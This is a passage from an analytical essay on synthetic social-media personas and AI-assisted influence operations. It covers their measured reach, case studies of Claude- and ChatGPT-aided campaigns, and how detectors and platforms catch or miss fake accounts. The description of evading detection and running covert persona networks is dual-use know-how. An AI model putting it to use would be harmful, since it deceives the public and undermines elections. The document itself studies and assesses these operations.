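| Other accounts in the group Silverman and Mantzarlis found | 9 | Nearly 2 million | 220,000 |
| Personas pictured with celebrities | 6 | 1 million | 170,000 |
| Personas promoting a gambling site | 23 | More than 2 million | 90,000 |
| Emily Hart | 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
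| Canadian deepfake network, TikTok only | 257 | 30,500 to 61,000 | 120 to 240 |

The celebrity group comes from Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes*, and the gambling group from its *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website*. Instagram later removed 21 of the 23 gambling accounts. The pro-Trump avatars would fall in the lower half of the table, since the account Trump shared had 51,000 followers and the Times singled out those with more than 35,000.

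Foster had more than four times as many followers as the nine similar accounts had on average, and about 20 times as many as the avatar that Trump shared. Averages also hide variation within each group. One persona in the celebrity group received more than 3.2 million likes for pictures with the wrestler John Cena, over three times the combined follower count of all six accounts. The success of a single post can therefore be a poor indicator of the account's lasting audience, or of how the other accounts in the group perform.

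Even these figures make personas look more successful than they are, because investigators tend to find the ones that already have an audience. Diaz learned of Foster from Spanish sports media, which had covered her because her pictures had spread. If ten of 1,000 personas had 200,000 followers each and the rest had 200 each, those ten would have about 91% of the followers. A journalist whose chance of coming across a persona was proportional to its audience would then find a large one about nine times out of ten.

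Systematic searches reduce the problem but don't remove it. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming AI Pimping Industry* describes a list of about 900 AI influencer accounts. Alexios Mantzarlis compiled it after coming across one of them on Instagram, and he thought he could easily have found 900 more. The Times could find accounts through their shared scripts and characters, which brings in some unpopular ones. But these searches will probably miss a persona that nobody watches and that shares nothing with a known network.

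We mostly learn about failed personas when someone admits to them. Sam had also tried an Indian version, which failed, before Emily Hart, so only one of the three personas he described succeeded. Journalists found him because of that one. Bakshy and colleagues avoided this selection bias on Twitter by counting every cascade they could trace. A similar study of personas would follow a large batch of new accounts from their first post, and probably only the platforms have the data to do this.

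## What have AI-assisted influence operations achieved?

Most of the large personas that journalists have exposed seem to have been created to make money. People who run influence operations want to change opinions, which gives them a stronger reason to create opinion leaders. The most closely studied operation predates generative AI. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. What it achieved without generative AI is a baseline for judging what AI has added.

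### Russia's invented Americans

The agency invented Jenna Abrams, a blogger who wanted to bring back segregation and blamed political correctness for many of America's problems. She had nearly 70,000 Twitter followers at one point, according to The Daily Beast, and USA Today, Sky News, Yahoo Sports and many other outlets featured her in articles. Members of Donald Trump's campaign followed her or Pamela Moore, another conservative the agency invented, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two popular conservative Twitter personalities were just outed as Russian trolls* (2017).

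The agency's most successful account, TEN_GOP, posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans. *Twitterbots*, an analysis of the agency's accounts, puts its following at nearly 150,000 after less than two years. The account's 10,794 tweets drew more than six million retweets, about 560 each. A person seems to have run it by hand. TEN_GOP kept going for over 18 months despite repeated complaints from the real Tennessee Republican Party, according to DFRLab's *From Troll Farm to Trump* (2017). The Huffington Post and the Washington Post quoted it as a conservative voice.

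Accounts like these typically began by replying to prominent users in the communities they wanted to join, and later built a reputation with their own posts. Zhang, Lukito and colleagues, in *Assembling the Networks and Audiences of Disinformation*, found that the accounts then gained followers through retweets by partisan users and through media attention. On average, an account sat unused for 177 days before its first tweet and then stayed active for 429 days, or about 61 weeks. The earlier calculation of how many personas survive removal assumed that a following takes only 16 weeks to build.

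Few of the agency's accounts did this well. Five of them, including the three above, were the source of more than three quarters of the appearances of its tweets in the news. Those appearances were most common in early 2017, after the election.

### The effect on voters

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether the agency's tweets changed anyone's mind. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. They also collected every post made in the eight months before the election by accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian.

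An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In a sample of this size, 1% is about 15 people, so each must have had roughly 30,000 of these posts in their feed. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The sources were also concentrated, with 1% of the Russian accounts producing 89% of the Russian content that reached people's feeds.

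Most users didn't follow the Russian accounts but saw their posts when ordinary people they followed retweeted them. By election day, retweets made up 75–80% of exposures. This looks like the two-step flow, with real users passing on an invented source's message. However, the message mostly circulated among people who already agreed with it. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

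Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Twitter campaign and changes in people's views on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Because a small study can easily miss a real effect, they also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes on issues and polarisation, they could exclude anything above 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 8% of the population. They estimated the effect on Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range of −1.15 to 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, and Hillary Clinton would have needed other states too. The campaign is therefore very unlikely to have decided the election.

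The study didn't randomly assign people to see the tweets, and people may not have read every post in their feeds. Exposure was so concentrated that the results depend heavily on a few very exposed people, most of them probably committed Republicans. The results also don't cover Facebook or Instagram. Even so, no one has published a comparably direct measurement for any of the AI-assisted operations that followed.

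### Handing the work to AI

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University study, describes an early attempt to run an influence operation with language models. It identified at least 686 accounts on X that posed as American conservatives and had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. The network supported Trump, attacked four Democratic senators, and took sides in two Republican primaries. Some posts revealed the use of language models. One account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI, and others posted fragments of their instructions. The network later switched to a model with fewer restrictions.

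The accounts averaged 23.8 followers, most of them apparently fake. The whole network had received 2,453 reposts by mid-September, about one for every 53 posts. TEN_GOP got about 560 reposts per post, but the Russian agency's typical accounts, which did far worse, would be a fairer comparison.

The network didn't depend on followers, because its accounts only replied to other people's posts. Anyone reading a popular thread might scroll past one of these replies, so a typical reply got several dozen views. At 30 views each, the replies would have had about four million views in total. Linvill and Warren compare them to yard signs, which make a candidate look popular to people passing by. In that role, the accounts were voices in a crowd rather than opinion leaders, who have to be willing to talk. The accounts didn't respond when someone answered them. Both of the primary candidates the network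 backed lost, but this is weak evidence of its effect, since no one knows how they would have done without it.

Linvill and Warren think the network was probably domestic, because it focused on such specific American political races. They also think it cost little compared with the earlier troll farms. Companies were already selling similar services. Meta reported in 2024 that it had found 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts linked to the Israeli firm STOIC, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

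Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes a commercial operation that gave AI more control. The operator ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook, each with its own political leaning, for clients in several countries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote replies in the right language and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. A person still created the personas and set the clients' objectives, so the operation was well short of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about. But the accounts come closer to the definition of an AI-run persona than any of the popular avatars do.

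The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. According to Anthropic, the operator promoted moderate views and wanted steady, long-term engagement rather than popularity, so the lack of viral posts isn't necessarily a failure. The number of accounts is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because a persona can "engage with" people by liking their posts, and those people may never notice. Nobody has reported how many people answered the personas, followed them or changed their minds.

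### The Breakout Scale

AI companies often rate the impact of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published. It has six categories:

- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it appears on several platforms without reaching real communities there, or reaches real communities on only one platform.
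- Category Three: it reaches real communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: it spreads beyond social media to outlets such as radio or newspapers.
- Category Five: celebrities amplify it.
- Category Six: it provokes a policy response or calls for violence.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude and rates eight of them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) each rate one operation.

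| Operation | What the operators used | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts in the voice of ordinary citizens | One | Anthropic |
| Chinese campaign against US technology policy | Small accounts on X | One | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency with unknown clients | About 70 invented news sites and 320 X accounts | Two | Anthropic |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysian politics | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a news site | Two | Anthropic |
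| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | A cloned activist, AI avatars and the group's own media | Two | Anthropic |
| Russian campaign around an invented research institute | A website, fake users and Telegram channels | Three, at the lower end | OpenAI |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Personas and friendly channels on several platforms | Three | Anthropic |
| Fake news for supporters of a Bangladeshi party | Automated videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three | Anthropic |
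| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a copied NGO | Three | Anthropic |
| Russian campaign in the Central African Republic | A radio station | Four | Anthropic |

The rating depended little on the number of personas. The Turkish company's thousand accounts reached Category Two, while the Russian campaign in the Central African Republic reached Category Four with a radio station that broadcast its material every day. An investigation by All Eyes On Wagner found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had set up the station in 2017. Claude therefore had no part in building its audience. The operator used Claude to write scripts, draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score staff on their articles.

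The French agency's network is the clearest example of high output and low reach. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible response. In the network's first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts had links to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

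The companies don't seem to apply the scale consistently. OpenAI says Category Three requires some sign that an operation reached real audiences on several platforms. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation that rating because matching videos had appeared on several channels, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. It rated the French agency's network, which ran on its own websites and X accounts, as Category Two. The line between the two categories seems to depend partly on whether investigators think a channel is real.

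More importantly, the scale measures how far content travels, not whether anyone believes it. National newspapers quoted the Internet Research Agency's personas, which would put its operation in at least Category Four, yet Eady and colleagues detected no effect on opinions. A high rating therefore shows only that an operation had an opportunity to persuade people, though a low rating is fairly good evidence that it achieved little.

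### Borrowing real leaders

Diffusion research predicts that winning over a real opinion leader should cost less than building an artificial one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes a pattern consistent with this prediction. In 2016 Russian operators used an invented writer to place articles on independent news sites. In 2020 they recruited real freelance journalists, some of them American, who didn't know whom they were working for. In 2024 they covertly funded prominent right-leaning American influencers who already had large followings. These cases suggest that Russian operators prefer an existing audience, but don't show what it would have cost to build a persona with the same audience.

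Some operators now use personas to reach real opinion leaders. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes a Chinese company whose staff posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in America, to talk about America's failings. Nobody has reported that he did, but if he had, his viewers would have heard the criticism from someone they had chosen to watch.

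The Iranian opposition campaign went further by copying a real activist. Its operators gave Claude about 8,400 of his Telegram posts so that it could imitate his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. This is probably the nearest any documented operation has come to opinion leadership in the original sense, because the operators exploited trust the activist had built over time, which an invented persona can't easily acquire. Anthropic doesn't report whether the conversations changed the contacts' views.

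Influence operations can also easily exploit the reputations of real experts. The International Burke Institute, which the Russian campaign promoted, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" in ways that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them with the wrong author's name. The campaign's social media posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

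In the campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write testimony for two real people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council, without mentioning the Emirates. In its summary of trends, Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered, but in its account of the case it says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

### The 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Russian operators mostly impersonated real people. From early September, AI-generated videos on X showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that a project tracking pro-Russian bots traced the videos to a network called Matryoshka.

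Some clips reached 200,000 views within an hour, then stopped gaining views, and drew almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg's reporters concluded that bots had inflated the numbers, so the view counts are close to useless as a measure of audience. The inflated counts might still make a clip look popular to viewers or to the platform's ranking software, or impress whoever pays the operators.

A different Russian group, which researchers call Storm-1516, had more success with a video of an unknown man. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted the video, in which the man falsely claimed to have been assaulted as a pupil by James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. Brandt writes that it had more than 850,000 views in its first day, until X suspended the account, while Meduza gives 1.3 million views for one post. Nobody has published how many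 of these views came from real people. The analysis company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar false accusation against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

The accuser resembles a synthetic persona, because viewers had never heard of him and had only his story to judge by. But the operators had taken the name and photo of a real man, who told the fact-checkers at Lead Stories that he wasn't the person in the video. A reporter who looks up a stolen name will find a real person, but that person can deny the story. Another video misused the name and picture of Haya Akbik, a former intern for Sherrod Brown, who was running for the Senate in Ohio. She told the Associated Press that the claims were "completely made up", according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

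The account that posted the Talarico video was about a month old, so its own followers probably don't explain the video's reach. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, writes that 15 bots shared it at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. Shalev's newsletter is strongly partisan, so this needs better confirmation. If it is right, the operators needed only a believable story and one large account willing to repeat it. X removed the original posts, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

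Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also repeated the false claim, as did the AI summaries in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Brandt explains that chatbots are most likely to make this mistake in the first hours of a story, when they have little reliable information to draw on. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots.

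Brandt argues that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a post and can reach a much broader audience. The first point is plausible, since people who consult a chatbot presumably trust it somewhat. The second is harder to accept, because NewsGuard asked about the accusation directly, and voters who did the same had probably already heard about it. The chatbots would then have confirmed the rumour to people who were checking it, instead of spreading it to new people. That could still matter a good deal, because the people who check may be the ones still making up their minds.

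### Why the effects are small or unknown

The simplest explanation for small effects is that few people see the content. Anthropic reports that most of the activity it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state media. People who do see the content tend to agree with it already, as Eady and colleagues found in their study of the 2016 US election. They point out that ordinary election campaigns, which have far more money and don't need to hide, usually have very small effects on votes.

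Nobody has measured the effect of most operations, partly because each company sees only part of the process. An AI company can watch an operator plan a campaign and write posts, but can't follow the posts after publication. A social media platform can count views but doesn't usually know what viewers thought before or after seeing a post. Operators also often combine AI with ordinary websites and accounts, and sometimes use several AI models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Eady and colleagues could study the 2016 Russian campaign only because they had surveys from the right months and could match them to people's Twitter feeds.

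The public cases may not be typical either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable ones, which should make operations look more impressive than they usually are. But careful operators are harder to catch. The company also stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so the low reach of those campaigns doesn't show what they would have achieved. AI companies also benefit from reporting that they found misuse early.

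Many operators may not need to persuade the public, because people who sell influence as a service depend more on what their customers believe. The Turkish company's software displayed likes and views for each of its targets, and the operator asked for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. A client who pays for such numbers may be satisfied with them. The person behind the Kenyan posts used the same template to advertise shops.

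### Do the operations fail?

The best-studied influence operation had no detectable effect, and AI-assisted ones have mostly reached fewer people. This might suggest that influence operations don't work, but the usual objection is that researchers look for quick changes in individual opinions across a whole country, and so miss effects that are slow, local or indirect.

The reply has some merit for slow effects. The Internet Research Agency was creating Twitter accounts by May 2014, but the surveys that Eady and colleagues used began in April 2016, so any earlier change of opinion would already have been in their baseline. However, the chatbot experiments found little evidence that persuasion builds up over weeks or lasts for months. A persona that people follow for years might do better, but no one has tested one.

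Local effects would also be easy to miss. A national sample of 1,496 people averages about 30 people per state, far too few to detect a shift in one town or one primary. The Clemson network posted more than 2,800 times about a single congressional primary in Arizona, where a small number of votes might matter. The man behind the Bangladeshi operation aimed his videos at rural party supporters with limited literacy, who probably don't often answer online surveys.

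Agenda-setting means influencing which subjects people think about, even if their opinions stay the same. The best evidence that influence operations have done this is the Russian personas' appearances in the press. But a journalist looking for an angry conservative in 2016 could have quoted a real one, so the agency changed the news only where its personas supplied something that real people weren't already saying. The Chinese campaign against American data centres is weak evidence for the same reason, since its operators drew on a regional newspaper's reporting about electricity prices. OpenAI also found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts.

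Influence operations may have an effect by making people believe that they work. Eady and colleagues suggest that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. This effect doesn't require a persuasive persona, or even many readers. When investigators expose an operation, they also publicize it. Stating its likely reach in the same report, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, seems a sensible way to limit this effect.

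These replies identify real gaps in the evidence, but they don't show that the operations had an effect. The view that the operations failed seems right about mass posting by unknown accounts, which is what most AI-assisted operations have done so far. It is much less certain where operators control a trusted channel, and the Central African radio station would be a good place to test it. Researchers could survey people just inside and just outside the station's broadcasting range, ideally more than once, and compare how their views of Russia and France change.

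## How often are synthetic personas detected, and how soon?

We know about the fake accounts in the previous sections because somebody caught them. Investigators can examine a single account's profile and behaviour, look for signs of AI in its text or pictures, look for accounts that act together, check where the operator is, or rely on their own judgement. Software now does well in published tests, but detecting personas on real platforms is much harder, partly because people far outnumber personas there.

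### The fox8 botnet

One of the first botnets known to use a language model was discovered because its operator carelessly let it post some of ChatGPT's refusals on Twitter. These refusals often explain that ChatGPT is an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. In a sample of 100, 76 seemed to be people sharing ChatGPT's output. But many of the suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts that they named fox8 after one of the sites.

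The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, posted stolen selfies and averaged 74 followers each. Botometer, a widely used bot detector that considers more than 1,000 features of an account, rated nearly all of them as human. Its designers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and even experts found it hard to identify the bots one at a time.

OpenAI's detector for AI-written text did better. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets and chose the cut-off that best separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts. The F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, was 0.84 out of a possible 1. But the same cut-off labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%) as bots. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector also scored "thank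 you" and "amen" above the cut-off.

### Text and single accounts

OpenAI later withdrew its detector because it was unreliable. Newer detectors learn from more realistic examples. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They then trained software to distinguish what a person wrote in a discussion from what an AI imitating that person wrote at the same point.

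Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written item a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For single posts, the best detectors tested reached 0.97 on the imitations but only 0.72 on the fox8 tweets, which were not in their training data. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised the fox8 result to 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. A persona has to post often to lead opinion, which gives a detector many posts to average.

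Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may do much worse against today's bots. The fox8 tweets date from 2023, and the data include only bots that revealed themselves. In their data, text from a larger language model was harder to detect than text from a smaller one. The researchers also advise against using detector scores to ban accounts automatically, because the software sometimes mistakes real people for bots.

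*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses behaviour as a clue. It records whether each of an account's posts is original, a reply or a repost, then compresses that sequence as a computer compresses a file. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. By combining this with profile details, the posts themselves and scores from two AI-text detectors, it classified 98.5% of accounts correctly in the fox8 data and 97.5% in BotSim-24, a set of simulated accounts. Neither set contains a real persona from the past two years.

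*Beyond Content* (2026) uses the sequence of an account's public actions to separate the Internet Research Agency's Reddit accounts from ordinary users. This method could still work if AI text became indistinguishable from human text, but people ran the agency's accounts, and an AI-run persona may behave differently.

### Coordination

Platforms often look for groups of accounts instead. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) gives Meta's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which several accounts or other assets work together to mislead people and fake accounts are central to the effort. Investigators look for timing, links or reposts so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be acting independently.

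The fox8 bots were easy to detect this way. They followed each other in a dense cluster, and the chance that one bot had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among other accounts that had posted the same phrase about AI. Yang and Menczer say such methods can be very precise in one case but often don't carry over to others, because each study defines similarity differently.

Real fans and protesters can also post the same slogan within an hour of each other, and Schroeder and colleagues say it is a challenge to distinguish this from malicious coordination. Swarms that vary their wording would make that even harder.

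*TeleTwin* (2026) describes a way to test for such mistakes. The researchers add artificial campaigns to up to 195 ordinary Telegram channels that discuss a crisis, so they know which channels are fake. They set each detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels, then count how many ordinary channels it wrongly flags on each side of the conflict. They write that a detector that flags one side more would be "learning politics rather than coordination".

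Outside such tests, there is usually no verified record of which accounts are fake. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) includes an analysis by the company Cyabra, which classed 22% of 3,622 profiles that had discussed Russia's September 2025 drone incursion into Poland as inauthentic. Cyabra's analysts reviewed its findings by hand, but nobody knows the true share.

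### Human judgement

People are poor at recognising AI-generated pictures, even when they know that some are fake. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants told real portraits from AI-generated ones with 54% accuracy, slightly better than guessing. They probably knew more about AI than most people, and they needed more than ten seconds per picture to do clearly better than chance, which is longer than most people look at a profile photo.

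*What Your Posts Reveal* (2026) tested whether people could identify AI-generated images on a website designed to look like a social media platform. Participants judged about 61% of all the images correctly but only about 37% of the AI-generated ones, mistaking most of these for real. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) had 1,664 people judge real portraits and AI-generated ones from image generators available in July 2025. Participants using computers did 3.65 percentage points better than those using phones.

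Whole accounts can also be hard to judge. Participants in *SimSpark* (2025) struggled to tell real users from simulated ones with consistent identities and habits. People may do better together, since one may notice a wrong uniform badge and another may recognise a stolen background. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) examines this on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members judge pictures and videos collectively.

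Forensic software can make amateurs more confident without making them more accurate. Silverman and Mantzarlis describe an X account, supposedly run by a research institute, that accused the New York Times in March 2026 of publishing a fabricated photo of a crowd in Tehran. Its operator had analysed screenshots of an Instagram post, which are useless for forensic analysis. The first post making the accusation had more than 600,000 views before the account deleted the claim.

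### Why most flagged accounts may be real people

Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are synthetic personas, and a detector catches 90% of the personas but wrongly flags 5% of the real people. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 personas and 49,500 of the 990,000 real people, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts are personas.

In a typical test, where about half the accounts are fake, 95% of the accounts the same detector flagged would be personas. But on the platform, even with a detector as accurate as TRACE-Bot, only 39% of flagged accounts would be personas if it misjudged 1.54% of personas and 1.54% of people.

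Reducing false alarms raises the share of personas among flagged accounts much more than catching more personas does. If the original detector caught every persona but still flagged 5% of real people, that share would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it still caught 90% of personas but flagged only 0.5% of real people, the share would be 65%.

Moderators could check the flagged accounts by hand, but at five minutes each, 58,500 accounts would take 4,875 hours, and people aren't very good at spotting personas. It helps more to search groups that are already suspicious. In a group where 20% of accounts are personas, 82% of the accounts the original detector flagged would be personas. This is one reason investigators often begin with a shared website or script, as Yang and Menczer did.

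### X's country display

A platform can also use what it knows about an operator's location. In late November 2025, X began showing the country or region it believes each account operates from. According to Indicator, X also shows how each account connects to the platform and how many times it has changed its username.

Users soon found accounts that posed as American but seemed to be run from other countries. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) mentions @MAGANationX, which described itself as a "Patriot Voice for We The People" and appeared to be in Eastern Europe, and @American, which appeared to be in Pakistan. An Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers appeared to be in Nigeria. According to Dawn, its owner had claimed to have voted for Trump in 2024. X suspended @American and the Ivanka Trump account, but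 it's unclear which rules they had broken.

Other accounts had invented identities. Axios (2025) reported that the investigator Benjamin Strick had found several accounts of supposed Trump-supporting women that operated from Thailand. Researchers had warned about a similar network during the 2024 election, whose accounts used stolen photos of European models to pose as independent women who supported Trump. According to Oman Observer's *Based in US or Nigeria?*, X's data seemed to prove the researchers right, which suggests that at least some of the accounts were still online a year later.

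Some of the accounts may have belonged to an influence operation. BBC Verify found accounts of supposed Scots that posted almost entirely in favour of Scottish independence but used X through an Iranian app, according to Dawn (2025). Two of them then changed their settings to show a region instead of a country. Darren Linvill, whose team at Clemson University had long suspected that the Iranian government controlled such accounts, told Michigan Public that X's data supported this. But he and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University thought most accounts posing as American did so for money.

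X's location data contained errors. Three NBC journalists found that X placed them in countries they had recently visited. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", apparently including that of a man whose profile mentioned a British app store. He then posted a video of himself among tents and said he had only ever left Gaza to study in London. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed some errors on an old database and on accounts created through a virtual private network. He also promised 99.99% accuracy after an update, but Ortutay (2025) points out in *Elon Musk might have just accidentally revealed that a lot of MAGA* that outsiders can't check this. She adds that at least one user faked screenshots to make real Americans look foreign. Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) covers more serious risks,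 such as governments using the data against critics abroad.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what the display achieved. The study followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data matched that claim for half of them and contradicted it for the rest. The study compared how the two groups' activity changed between the seven weeks before the launch and the 14 weeks after.

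Accounts whose claimed location was contradicted posted 13.1% less than they otherwise would have. The drop was 29.2% for accounts in Africa and 24.4% for those in Asia. Accounts in Europe showed no clear drop, perhaps because more of their owners are Americans who really moved there. Before the launch, the contradicted accounts had posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the others but hadn't leaned further left or right, which fits the view that many of them were run for money.

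The number of reposts and replies per post didn't measurably change for the contradicted accounts, probably because X shows the location on a profile page that few readers open. X suspended 3.0% of these accounts and 0.3% of the others, but Chuai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the suspensions came before or after the launch. They also stress that a wrong location doesn't prove deception. A check like this may therefore do little harm to a persona with loyal followers.

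### Tests with purchased fake accounts

Detection is easier to measure when researchers know from the start which accounts are fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga therefore buys fake engagement and watches how platforms respond. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the engagement.

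| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

On average, platforms had removed 50.4% of the accounts after five weeks, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. This is a real improvement, but the average counts each platform equally and would be 43% without VKontakte, a Russian network. On VKontakte, likes and comments also stayed visible even after the accounts behind them were deleted.

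User reports led to few removals. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms after five weeks. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%. TikTok removed fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it directly but left it on the others.

If platforms removed accounts at a steady pace, a loss of 50.4% in five weeks would mean losing about 13% of the remaining accounts each week. By the survival calculation used earlier, about 11% of accounts would then last 16 weeks, compared with 88% at TikTok's rate.

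These accounts are poor stand-ins for a persona, though, because most of them exist to deliver likes and follows in bulk, which is the behaviour platforms look for. The 28 accounts that the researchers set up to publish the posts are a closer match. For one AI persona, software wrote the text, made pictures of the same character and successfully published everything on all the platforms without human help. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four of the researchers' accounts there, and X had removed two of four. The researchers mention no removals elsewhere. Four accounts per platform is a tiny sample, but the results suggest that a new persona that posts and buys some engagement can often last two months.

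### Does prominence lead to exposure?

The cases with known dates give only limited support to the idea that famous personas are detected sooner, although a larger following means more people who might notice something odd.

| Account | Audience | How long it lasted | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Foster, the invented soldier | About 1 million followers | Three to four months | Journalists |
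| Ivanka Trump fan account | More than 1 million followers | About 15 years, under several names | Users of X's country display |
| TEN_GOP, Russia's fake Tennessee Republicans | Nearly 150,000 followers | More than 18 months | The real state party |
| Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview | More than 10,000 karma points in total | Up to four months | Reddit and the researchers |
| Account that posted the false Talarico video | Few followers of its own, it seems | About a month | Fact-checkers and researchers |

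The Ivanka Trump account may have had a different purpose, or even a different owner, for most of those 15 years. Foster's fame helped to expose her, because her pictures with footballers attracted sports reporters. But TEN_GOP was far more prominent than most of the Russian agency's accounts and lasted longer than their average of 61 weeks of activity. This doesn't show that fame protected it, because an account that survives longer has more time to gain followers. Popular accounts would therefore tend to have long histories even if popularity made exposure more likely.

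An account's prominence matters most for detection by journalists, because they need a story. AI companies can catch an operator before anyone has seen a post, and platforms can act on technical data regardless of an account's audience. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate on AI and energy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X removed the accounts.

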